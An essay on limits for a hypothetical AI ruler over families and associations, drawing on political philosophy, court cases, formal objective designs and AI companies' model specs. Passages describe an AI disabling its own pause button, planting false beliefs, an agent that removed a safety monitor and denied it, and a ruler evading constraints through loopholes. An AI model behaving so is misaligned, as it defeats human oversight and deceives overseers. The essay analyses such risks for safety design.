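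People who leave also need somewhere to go. Levy rejects Nozick's picture of a society made up entirely of self-contained communities because dissenters need neutral places, such as cities, to meet others and start new groups. Under an AI ruler, those places would also belong to the ruler.

Groups can trap outsiders too. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical case in which white residents refuse to associate with a black family and ostracise any white neighbour who won't join in. Nobody uses force, yet the result is close to apartheid, and the family may have no practical way out. The exit rule would allow this, so it needs to be paired with a law against discrimination.

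### Subsidiarity

Pope Pius XI gave the best-known statement of subsidiarity in the encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931). He complained that the old associations had collapsed, leaving almost nothing between individuals and the state, which was now overwhelmed with the associations' former duties. He called it an injustice to give a higher body "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do". He wrote that higher bodies should help the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them". He accepted that changed conditions had made some tasks too large for small associations.

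This rule could fail to protect families from a very capable ruler. If a family keeps only the tasks it does better than anyone else, an AI that cooks, teaches and nurses better than parents could take nearly all of them. The European Union's treaty guards against this by letting the Union act in areas it shares with its member states only if they cannot achieve the aim sufficiently themselves and the Union could achieve it better. Pius also wrote about what smaller bodies can do, not what they do best. On this reading, parents who feed their children adequately may keep doing so even if the ruler's meals would be healthier.

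But the rule protects families only if someone other than the ruler decides what is adequate. A ruler that set the standard itself could raise it a little every year until no family met it, and sincerely describe each increase as progress. It could also use Pius's exception by arguing that children now need an education no parent can give.

Subsidiarity also protects small bodies, such as families, from large ones more than it protects people from small bodies. Pius thought mothers should work mainly at home, and called it "an intolerable abuse" for a father's low wage to force them into outside jobs. Nozick's emphasis on individual rights might do more to help a wife who wanted such a job.

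In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) applies subsidiarity to technology companies. He notes that private, often transnational companies now drive technical development and have more resources than many governments, so an AI ruler might not be a government in the usual sense. A company whose system ran a country's schools, clinics and clubs could absorb smaller bodies as thoroughly as a ministry could. Leo offers a better model in the biblical story of Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section and listening to its concerns. Machines could have built the walls faster, but Leo values the relationships that people rebuild by working together.

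### Proportionality

European human rights law already limits how governments may override families. In *Strand Lobben and Others v. Norway* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a boy taken into care at three weeks old. The Norwegian authorities had judged that neglect was threatening his life. When he was three, they ended his mother's parental rights and let his foster parents adopt him. A Norwegian court upheld this after a three-day hearing with 21 witnesses.

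The European Court ruled by 13 votes to 4 that Norway had violated both the mother's and the son's right to family life. The mother had since married and had a second child, but the Norwegian court had relied on expert reports that were two years old. She had seen her son so rarely that the visits were poor evidence of how well she could look after him. The Norwegian court had also called the boy vulnerable without explaining why he still was after three years of foster care. Norway had to pay the mother 25,000 euros.

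The judgment's principles would apply well to an AI ruler. The Court gives weight to whether officials tried to support the family before removing a child. Parents must be able to present their case. Officials should treat care as temporary, and their duty to work towards reuniting the family grows stronger over time. Governments have wide latitude to remove a child from danger, but the Court examines later steps, such as cutting contact with the parents, more strictly. It allows adoption against the parents' wishes only in exceptional circumstances, because adoption leaves no real prospect of reunion.

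The Court also quotes a 2015 resolution of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which states that a better environment elsewhere "is not enough" to justify taking a child from its parents. That principle would block the ruler's plan for universal public homes even if the ruler's forecast were correct.

A critic could object that the aim of reunion puts parents' ties ahead of children's. *Child protection and child-centrism* (Skivenes, 2019) contrasts the judgment with a 2017 ruling in the same case, in which a smaller panel of the Court found no violation. That panel emphasised the boy's interests, his need for permanence and his ties to the family he lived with. By 2019 he was about 11 and could hardly have remembered any other home.

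The Court partly accepts this point, agreeing that after a long time a child's interest in staying where they are may outweigh the parents' interest in reunion. But it also holds that authorities can't justify an adoption by the lack of a bond if their own failures caused it. Otherwise an agency could win any case by delaying it. The Court's *Press country profile* of Norway summarises a later case about a Somali mother. Because her son had been with his foster parents for so long, she did not ask for him back, but she wanted him to keep his cultural and religious roots. The Court ruled in 2021 that Norway had violated her rights too.

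If an independent court can return a child whenever the AI ruler has failed to prove its case, the AI no longer has the final word on child protection. Someone who wants an AI to have the final word on everything can't accept such review, but people who want an AI to run most things well might gladly accept it, since the AI could still manage other things, such as the power grid.

### Discretion

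The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic argument against fixed limits. In a 1790s critique of the French revolutionaries' declaration of rights, he argued that a government should keep a right as long as it benefits society and abolish it once abolition would be better. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog holds a fairly similar view today, but wants any early handoff of power to AI to be reversible.

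The argument is serious, since any fixed rule will sometimes require a bad result, such as leaving a child in a dangerous home because nobody could prove the danger in time. A ruler that understood the case better than the people who wrote the rule would still have to allow this.

Nozick objected that adding up welfare ignores the fact that people are separate. SuperSummary, a study guide, quotes his view that "using one of these people for the benefit of others, uses him", and that no larger being gains from the sacrifice. If the ruler moves a contented child to a public home to raise the national total, the other children's gains do not make up for that child's loss. A utilitarian can reply that leaving things alone also sacrifices somebody, such as a second child who is left in a violent home to protect the contented child's home. This reply works against a rule that forbids all intervention,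 but proportionality would let the ruler help the second child without moving the first.

Levy raises a more practical problem. He writes that "get all the answers right, in every case" is not useful advice for political action, so people have to choose arrangements that get more answers right more often. He was writing about human institutions, and an AI might get far more cases right. But a ruler can still be less accurate than it thinks. Imagine 1,000 overrides, each of which gains 1 point of welfare if it is right and loses 30 if it is wrong. A ruler that believes it is right 99% of the time expects

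990 × 1 − 10 × 30 = 690 points

If it is really right 95% of the time, it gets

950 × 1 − 50 × 30 = −550 points

The overrides do good overall only if the ruler is right more than about 96.8% of the time. A ruler that knew it was right only 95% of the time would hold back without being told to, so a fixed limit is most useful when the ruler is overconfident. Without a fixed limit, the only protection against overconfidence is the ruler's own estimate of how often it is right. But if the ruler is right 99% of the time, a rule that blocked all these overrides would lose 690 points.

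### Four cases

Four invented cases show where the rules differ.

In the *violent household*, a man regularly beats his partner and their eight-year-old son. The partner wants to leave but has no money.

The *sect* owns all its members' property. Anyone who leaves gets nothing, and relatives must stop speaking to them. Children leave school at 14. All the adults tell the ruler they are happy.

In the *commune*, 60 adults agree to raise their children together in a shared house. Parents can visit at any hour, take their child back, or leave the commune with a fair share of its property.

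In the *free service* case, the ruler offers excellent free sport, music and childcare. Nobody has to use them, but within five years every local club has closed.

| Case | Exit | Subsidiarity | Proportionality | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent household | Step in | Step in, because the family cannot protect its own members | Step in, removing the man before the child if that is enough | Step in |
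| Sect | Kukathas: leave it alone. Okin: help people leave and educate the children | Unclear | Stop proven harm to particular people, but leave the sect in place | Dissolve it if that would raise welfare |
| Commune | Allow | Allow, since parents can take back their role | Allow, unless it seriously harms a child | Allow it, ban it or make everyone join |
| Free service | Allow | Redesign it to support the clubs | Allow | Allow it if people gain more than they lose |

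Every rule lets the ruler stop the violence, so child abuse is a poor argument for giving it unlimited discretion. The rules differ mainly in how the ruler should act. Under proportionality, the ruler would first remove the father and give the mother money and a safe home, because taking the boy from both parents would punish him for what his father did. Kukathas's critics worry that he would be slower to intervene if a whole community approved of the beatings.

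The sect is a harder case, and courts have faced similar ones. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada considered the claim of two Hutterites who wanted a share of their colony's property after it expelled them. The court refused, out of respect for the colony's religious autonomy. One judge dissented because the colony's rules made it almost impossible for people born there to change their religion. The majority's ruling fits Kukathas's version of exit, and the dissent fits Okin's.

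Subsidiarity gives no clear answer about the sect because the principle protects individuals as well as groups at every level. The sect is a small body that can run its own affairs, so on that ground the ruler should leave it alone. But Pius began with individuals, and thought it wrong to take from them what they could do by their own effort. A sect that takes over its members' money and friendships takes away what they could manage themselves, as he feared the state would do to associations.

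A proportionality rule can give a sect too much protection. In 2008 Texas officials took 439 children and young women from a polygamous sect's ranch after allegations of forced underage marriage. The state's supreme court upheld a ruling against the removals. Officials had not shown that each child was in immediate danger, and they could have tried gentler measures, such as keeping the accused men away. The state later concluded that twelve girls at the ranch had been married between the ages of 12 and 15. Requiring proof for each child spared many families a mass separation but made it harder to protect those twelve girls quickly.

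If the ruler has discretion, it may close the commune when it goes badly, even if the adults and children want to stay. If the commune goes well, the ruler may conclude that every child should live in one. Under the other rules, the commune's success gives other parents a reason to copy it, but the ruler has no right to make them.

Only subsidiarity clearly counts against the free service. The exit rule allows it because nobody uses force, and proportionality does not apply because the ruler overrides no decision. But people who dislike the service may have no club left to join, and would then have to use it or do without. Under subsidiarity, the ruler would have to offer the clubs money, halls or trained coaches before competing with them. Some clubs would still close, and the ruler would not have to rescue one that nobody wanted.

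### The Soviet, kibbutz and Oneida experiments

Discretion would have permitted the whole Soviet experiment, because the planners of 1918 sincerely expected it to make people better off. It would also have permitted the reversal of 1936 if the leaders had expected the abortion ban to do the same. Exit and proportionality would have allowed the canteens and creches but forbidden the 1929 law that stopped congregations from opening libraries. They would also have forbidden the ban on adoption, since nobody had shown that every adopting household would harm a child. Exit would have favoured the right to divorce, and Okin's version would have required the state to make sure that wives had an income and a room before it called them free.

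Subsidiarity would have allowed creches that helped working parents, but not a plan to take over the family's work until the family disappeared. The women who asked in 1927 to have the canteens back could have had them under any of the rules.

Nozick would have permitted the kibbutz, provided that people could leave. Okin would have asked what children could do if they wanted to leave, and whether a small grant was enough for an adult to start again after working there for 20 years. Subsidiarity would have barred the Israeli state from closing the children's houses, but it also counts against the kibbutz, which took over night-time care that parents could have provided. Proportionality also depends on who is doing the overriding. A state could not have closed the houses without evidence of serious harm to particular children, and a lower average rate of secure attachment would probably not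 have been enough. But if the kibbutz assembly counts as the authority, it failed the same test, because it separated babies from their parents every night without showing that any parent was dangerous.

Discretion would have let a ruler that was worried about attachment close the children's houses, even against the members' wishes.

At Oneida, an exit rule would have let adults practise complex marriage, and the more than 150 departures suggest that members could leave. No defensible version of it would have let Noyes have sex with girls who had grown up under his authority. Proportionality would have let a court remove Noyes and the other men involved without dissolving the commune. Subsidiarity would have slowed the response if officials had first asked the community to deal with the abuse itself, since the main offender was in charge. A ruler with discretion would presumably have stopped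 the abuse too, but it might have studied the breeding programme's 58 healthy children and decided to continue the programme without Noyes.

### When the rules conflict

These rules suit different acts, so a ruler can follow more than one. Exit is the best test of a renunciation, where adults give something up among themselves. Proportionality is the best test of an override, and it protects children who can't leave. Subsidiarity is the only one that deals well with substitution. All three would forbid abolishing the family by law. A government could adopt all three and still give the ruler discretion over most of what governments do.

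The combination would not remove the problem that Levy describes. The sect takes its children out of school at 14, and the rules conflict over whether the ruler may keep them in school. Under Okin's version of exit, the ruler must do so, because a girl with little schooling will struggle to live anywhere else. Under subsidiarity, the parents can argue that they can teach her what she needs. Under proportionality, the ruler would have to prove serious harm, and a short education may not qualify.

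The United States Supreme Court faced nearly the same question in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), and let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* reports an objection by Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro that this could leave the children unprepared to take part in the wider political community. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children in the case had told the court what she wanted.

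## How could such limits be written into an AI system?

Legislators can write a limit and leave hard cases, such as the schooling of Amish children, to judges. Developers who want to limit an AI ruler must also decide how the limit will affect its choices. They could penalize the AI for breaking up families or forbid it from doing so. They could make it unsure enough of its judgment to defer to parents. Or they could give it a goal other than welfare, such as increasing people's power over their own lives.

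### One village under different designs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a village has 50 families, each with one parent and one child. The ruler could open a public home that parents may use if they like. Ten would, and the village would gain 60 points of well-being. Or it could move all 50 children into public homes, against the wishes of 40 parents. It thinks this would probably gain 300 points but might lose 200. If it is 80% sure of the good result, it expects

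0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 200 = 200 points

If it is 98% sure, it expects 290. With no limit, it takes the children in both cases.

A *penalty* subtracts points for each child the ruler takes from an unwilling parent. At 5 points each, the penalty is 200. The ruler that is 80% sure now expects no net gain from compulsion, so it opens the voluntary home. The ruler that is 98% sure still expects 90 points after the penalty, so it takes the children. Any finite penalty fails if the expected gain is large enough, which here means above 260 points. Developers could raise the penalty to 50 points a child, which would raise that threshold to 2,060, but a ruler that plans for many generations may expect a gain that large. It might also expect few parents who grew up in public homes to object, so the penalty would shrink while the gains continued. Hendrycks's Eigenism has the same weakness.

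A *hard constraint* removes compulsion from the ruler's options before it compares their scores. The ruler then opens the voluntary home, however sure it is that compulsory homes would be better. If they would have been better, 40 children lose that benefit.

A *deferring* ruler treats people's choices as evidence about what is good for them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine unsure of what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off, provided it thinks the person judges well. Suppose the village ruler asks the parents first, and believes that the majority's verdict is right 90% of the time. The majority refuses. For the ruler that was 80% sure, the chance that the homes are good drops to

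(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

It now expects compulsion to lose about 46 points, so it leaves the children where they are. The ruler that was 98% sure is still 84% sure after the refusal, so it takes the children.

| Design | Ruler 80% sure | Ruler 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Takes all the children | Takes all the children |
| Penalty of 5 points a child | Opens the voluntary home | Takes all the children |
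| Hard constraint | Opens the voluntary home | Opens the voluntary home |
| Deference | Opens the voluntary home | Takes all the children |

Deference works best when the ruler is unsure what parents want, since they usually know that better than anyone else. It works badly if the ruler decides that parents are poor judges, because a ruler that thought their verdict no better than a coin toss would not change its plans when they refused. Goikhbarg thought parents were loving but ignorant, and he would have programmed the ruler to discount their judgment.

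### An objective built on human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI should increase people's ability to achieve whatever they might come to want. Their AI forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, partly because people's preferences change and are hard to infer.

For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates *v*, the probability that the person would achieve it by trying. The estimate allows for habits, mistakes, missing information and the way other people are likely to behave. The AI then adds up the squares:

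X = v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + …

The person's power, in bits, is log₂ X. Someone who can choose any one of four results with certainty has an X of 4, or two bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to results the person can reliably bring about. A choice between two certain results gives an X of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gives only 4 × (½)² = 1. Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents above 1, but used 2 in their experiment.

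To combine everybody's power at one moment, the AI uses

U = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/Xₙ)^1.1

The AI tries to keep the sum in brackets small because of the minus sign. Going from one option to two halves a person's contribution to that sum, while going from 100 to 101 barely changes it, so the AI has most reason to help people with few options. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the AI from giving people a lot of power in one period and very little in another.

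Finally, the AI adds up U over the future, giving slightly less weight to later periods, and usually picks the action with the highest total. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to always pick the highest, because maximizing an imperfect measure could damage something the measure leaves out.

They tested this in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the space. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go.

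In the village, suppose that each parent can now choose between two ways of bringing up a child, and that the voluntary home adds a third. A child will have four options as an adult, or ten after a public home that works. For a family that refuses the home, the sums are:

Voluntary home: 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 0.58

Compulsory home: 1/1 + 1/10 = 1.10

The AI chooses the smaller sum, so it leaves the child with the parent. It would do so even if the public home gave the child unlimited options, because the sum would still not fall below 1. Heitzig and Potham chose their formula so that no gain to one other person could make up for taking away someone's last choice between two things.

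The formula protects people much less when there are several beneficiaries. Suppose a parent and two children have two options each. If leaving the parent with only one option, and so no choice, gave each child ten, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.2, and the AI would do it. A ruler of a whole country could nearly always find more beneficiaries.

Few parents would have only one option left anyway, since a mother who loses her child can still change her job, her religion or her curtains, and the measure gives every goal the same importance. Suppose compulsory homes cut each parent's options from 1,000 to 500 but raised each child's from 400 to 1,000. The sum for the village would be about 0.16 with the voluntary home and 0.15 with compulsory ones, so the AI would choose the lower sum and take all the children. To prevent this, someone would have to tell it that bringing up a daughter matters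 more than choosing curtains, a kind of judgment Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid.

Heitzig and Potham's AI would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, especially if the action was irreversible, because waiting leaves people with a choice for longer. In one simple model, where people gave the wrong command 10% of the time, it asked twice. But Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that the AI might disable its own pause button if it judged itself very helpful, or give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them to achieve more. It might also gain more power than the people it was helping, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand.

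### Would it count a union?

Heitzig and Potham measure power person by person, so their AI would probably undervalue power that people have only in groups. Suppose 100 workers all want higher pay, and a strike needs 60 of them. The AI doesn't know what they want, so it averages over the goals each might have. If it assigns equal probability to four goals, one of which is higher pay, it expects about 25 workers to support a strike. It therefore calculates that a strike would almost never succeed, with or without a union, and that closing the union would take almost no power from the workers.

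The measure could still include some of a group's power. The AI's model of people includes their habits and social norms, so the AI might learn that neighbours help each other after a fire and then count this help towards each neighbour's power. Heitzig and Potham also expect their AI to improve collective decisions, though they mention groups only briefly, in a list of ways to make the calculations manageable.

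Developers could instead give each group its own X, as if it were a person. The union would then count, but so would a price-fixing cartel and the council of an abusive sect. A ruler could also raise its score by founding thousands of clubs that existed only on paper.

### What counts as a family?

A hard constraint needs a definition of what it protects, and a narrow definition could exclude many families. If developers defined a family as a married couple with their own children, the ruler could separate a grandmother from the grandson she was raising. The Soviet code of 1918 similarly ignored unregistered couples. The United Nations Human Rights Committee decided in 1990 that it could not give a standard definition of the family, because the concept differs between countries and even between regions of the same country.

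The European Court of Human Rights decides what counts as a family by looking for close personal ties in practice, rather than using a fixed list. This test would cover kinds of household that nobody has thought of yet. But someone has to judge whether the ties are close, and if the AI ruler were the judge, it could decide that a busy father and his son had no close ties.

It may be easier to define what the ruler must not do. The French law of 1791 and the Soviet law of 1929 forbade specific acts, such as electing a president, keeping accounts, helping members with money or opening a library. A rule could stop the ruler from banning any of these, whatever the group calls itself. It could also stop the ruler from separating a child from the people raising it unless a court has found serious harm to that child. This would protect a Hutterite couple, a kibbutz household and the grandmother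 without anyone having to decide which of them is a proper family.

### Exceptions and loopholes

Any such rule needs an exception for abuse, but the exception can end up covering more cases than the rule. A ruler that counted everything in UNICEF's definition of violent discipline as serious harm could remove most of the world's small children from their families without breaking its constraint. An independent court could keep the exception narrow, as long as the ruler did not choose the judges or supply all the evidence they saw.

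Developers would also have to decide how much risk the constraint allows. A ruler that could never risk breaking up a safe family could do almost nothing, since even a new road might lead to a divorce by changing someone's commute. But if the constraint allowed a 1% risk for each decision, a ruler that made 10,000 decisions just under that limit would break up about 100 safe families without violating the constraint.

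The ruler could also get round a ban by paying a private company to do what it was forbidden to do itself, or by taxing large flats until few parents could afford a child's bedroom. A ban on such indirect action is sensible but much harder to apply than a ban on taking children, because nearly every tax affects families somehow.

Substitution is even harder to limit. The ruler that emptied the playgroup took nothing from anybody, so neither the penalty nor the hard constraint in the village would have stopped it. Developers could penalise any shrinking of families and clubs, whatever the cause, but the ruler would then have a reason to keep people in them, for instance by cutting widows' pensions. Researchers who design penalties for side effects have met the same problem in simpler settings, where a machine that loses points for every change has a reason to stop other people from changing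 things.

A better rule would require the ruler to offer existing groups as much money per member as it spends on its own service. Parents who preferred their old playgroup could then afford the hall, and the others could leave. The rule would also subsidise some groups that treat their members badly, so it would still need the exception for proven harm.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

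AI companies already publish rules for their models, though these rules guide assistants, not rulers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The document compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful demonstrators, in a passage that Belshaw discusses on the blog Open Thinkering. Helping with an extreme and illegitimate seizure of control is one of a few things that Claude must never do, however good the argument for it.

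Askell and colleagues judge whether power is legitimate partly by whether people can still contest and undo it. A ruler that nobody can routinely overrule would do badly on this test even if it were kind. They protect families and associations less strongly, listing relationships, communities and traditions among many values that Claude should weigh. Such a value is closer to a penalty than to a hard constraint, because a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

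In its summary of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks first that Claude be safe, which includes "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI during the current phase of development". The phrase "current phase" leaves room for less oversight later. The constitution also covers only general-access models. Anthropic says on the document's web page that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. A system built to govern a country might be one of these.

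OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The company writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants its models to use judgment where their instructions run out while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Human agency, one of the Spec's five main values, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

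The passage most relevant to an AI ruler is OpenAI's warning, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. The model may point out consequences that people have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as their decision. This would rule out a common argument for compulsory homes, that parents would thank the ruler later.

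Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company keeps firm limits only where it thinks people need protection. Mowshowitz found that the strictest principles, the "red lines", had not changed. In the previous version of the rulebook, they included a promise not to let anyone use OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes (OpenAI, 2025). Closing every union by decree would presumably break that promise, though outcompeting unions with a better service might not.

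Mowshowitz also regrets that users can now override the rule on controlling side effects. Clubs usually decline as a side effect of something useful, so that rule might have protected them better than any red line.

Neither company wants its current models to act as welfare maximisers. In a March 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants them to follow instructions within its rules, because otherwise the company would be settling moral questions for everybody. An AI ruler would have to settle such questions every day, so its developers could not reuse either document unchanged.

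### Do models follow these documents?

Models follow such documents most of the time. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) split the published rules of three companies into 118 statements and used a model to write 20 test prompts for each. They then used each company's own models to judge whether its models' responses complied. Anthropic's models were judged compliant in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

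These figures probably understate how well models behave in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues looked for prompts likely to cause trouble. Some of the failures were also doubtful. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rules at the time called for only generic safety advice in an emergency. The study is also dated, since it tested models from 2024 and 2025 and used a 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution.

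More recent models still break rules. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent of its own had taken out a safety monitor and later denied it. Both companies admit that their models don't fully match their documents. An assistant that breaks a rule in one conversation usually does limited damage, and the company can retrain it. An AI ruler that misapplied a rule about families would do so across a whole country, and the people who noticed might be unable to correct it.

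### Who may change the limits?

Limits that nobody can change would preserve the moral mistakes of the people who wrote them. If developers in 1931 had entrenched the family as Pius XI described it, the AI ruler would still be trying to keep mothers at home. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, because he regards it as at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have ever faced. Bentham's Bulldog likewise wants an AI that can revise its values.

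But if the ruler can revise a limit whenever it is convinced that it should, the limit doesn't constrain it. The ruler is most likely to want a change when it is confident that compulsion would help, which is when the constraint in the village was useful. One answer is to let only citizens change the limits. The ruler could publish its reasons and evidence for a change, and citizens would vote on it.

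A very persuasive ruler might win any vote it wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's influence mostly fades within a year, so a country could require two votes at least a year apart, and forbid the ruler to campaign before either. This would help, although people would still depend on the ruler for much of what they knew about the subject. The delay would also do harm if the ruler were right, just as some children slept badly while the kibbutzim slowly decided about communal sleeping.

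### Small, voluntary, reversible trials

A ruler could test public homes without moving every child into them. It could build a few, invite parents to apply, and fill the places by lottery. The children who won places and those who didn't would come from similar families, so researchers could compare the two groups fairly. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the share of securely attached children from 60% to 70%, they would need about 360 children in each group, which in a country of millions would leave nearly every family as it was.

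For the trial to be voluntary, parents would need to be free to visit at any hour and to take their child home without losing money, a job or a flat. The trial should end on a fixed date unless the parents choose to continue, so that it stays reversible. People independent of the ruler should collect the results and publish them even if the homes do badly. The ruler should have to run such a trial before asking anyone to relax its limits, since a confident welfare maximiser would otherwise skip it.

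Trials like this are still a compromise. The children would not have volunteered, and returning a child to its parents after three unhappy years in a public home would not undo those years. An independent doctor or advocate should therefore be able to withdraw a child from the trial even if the parents wanted to continue. Some effects would also take decades to appear.

A successful trial would be a good reason to open more homes to parents who wanted them, but not to make anyone else use them.
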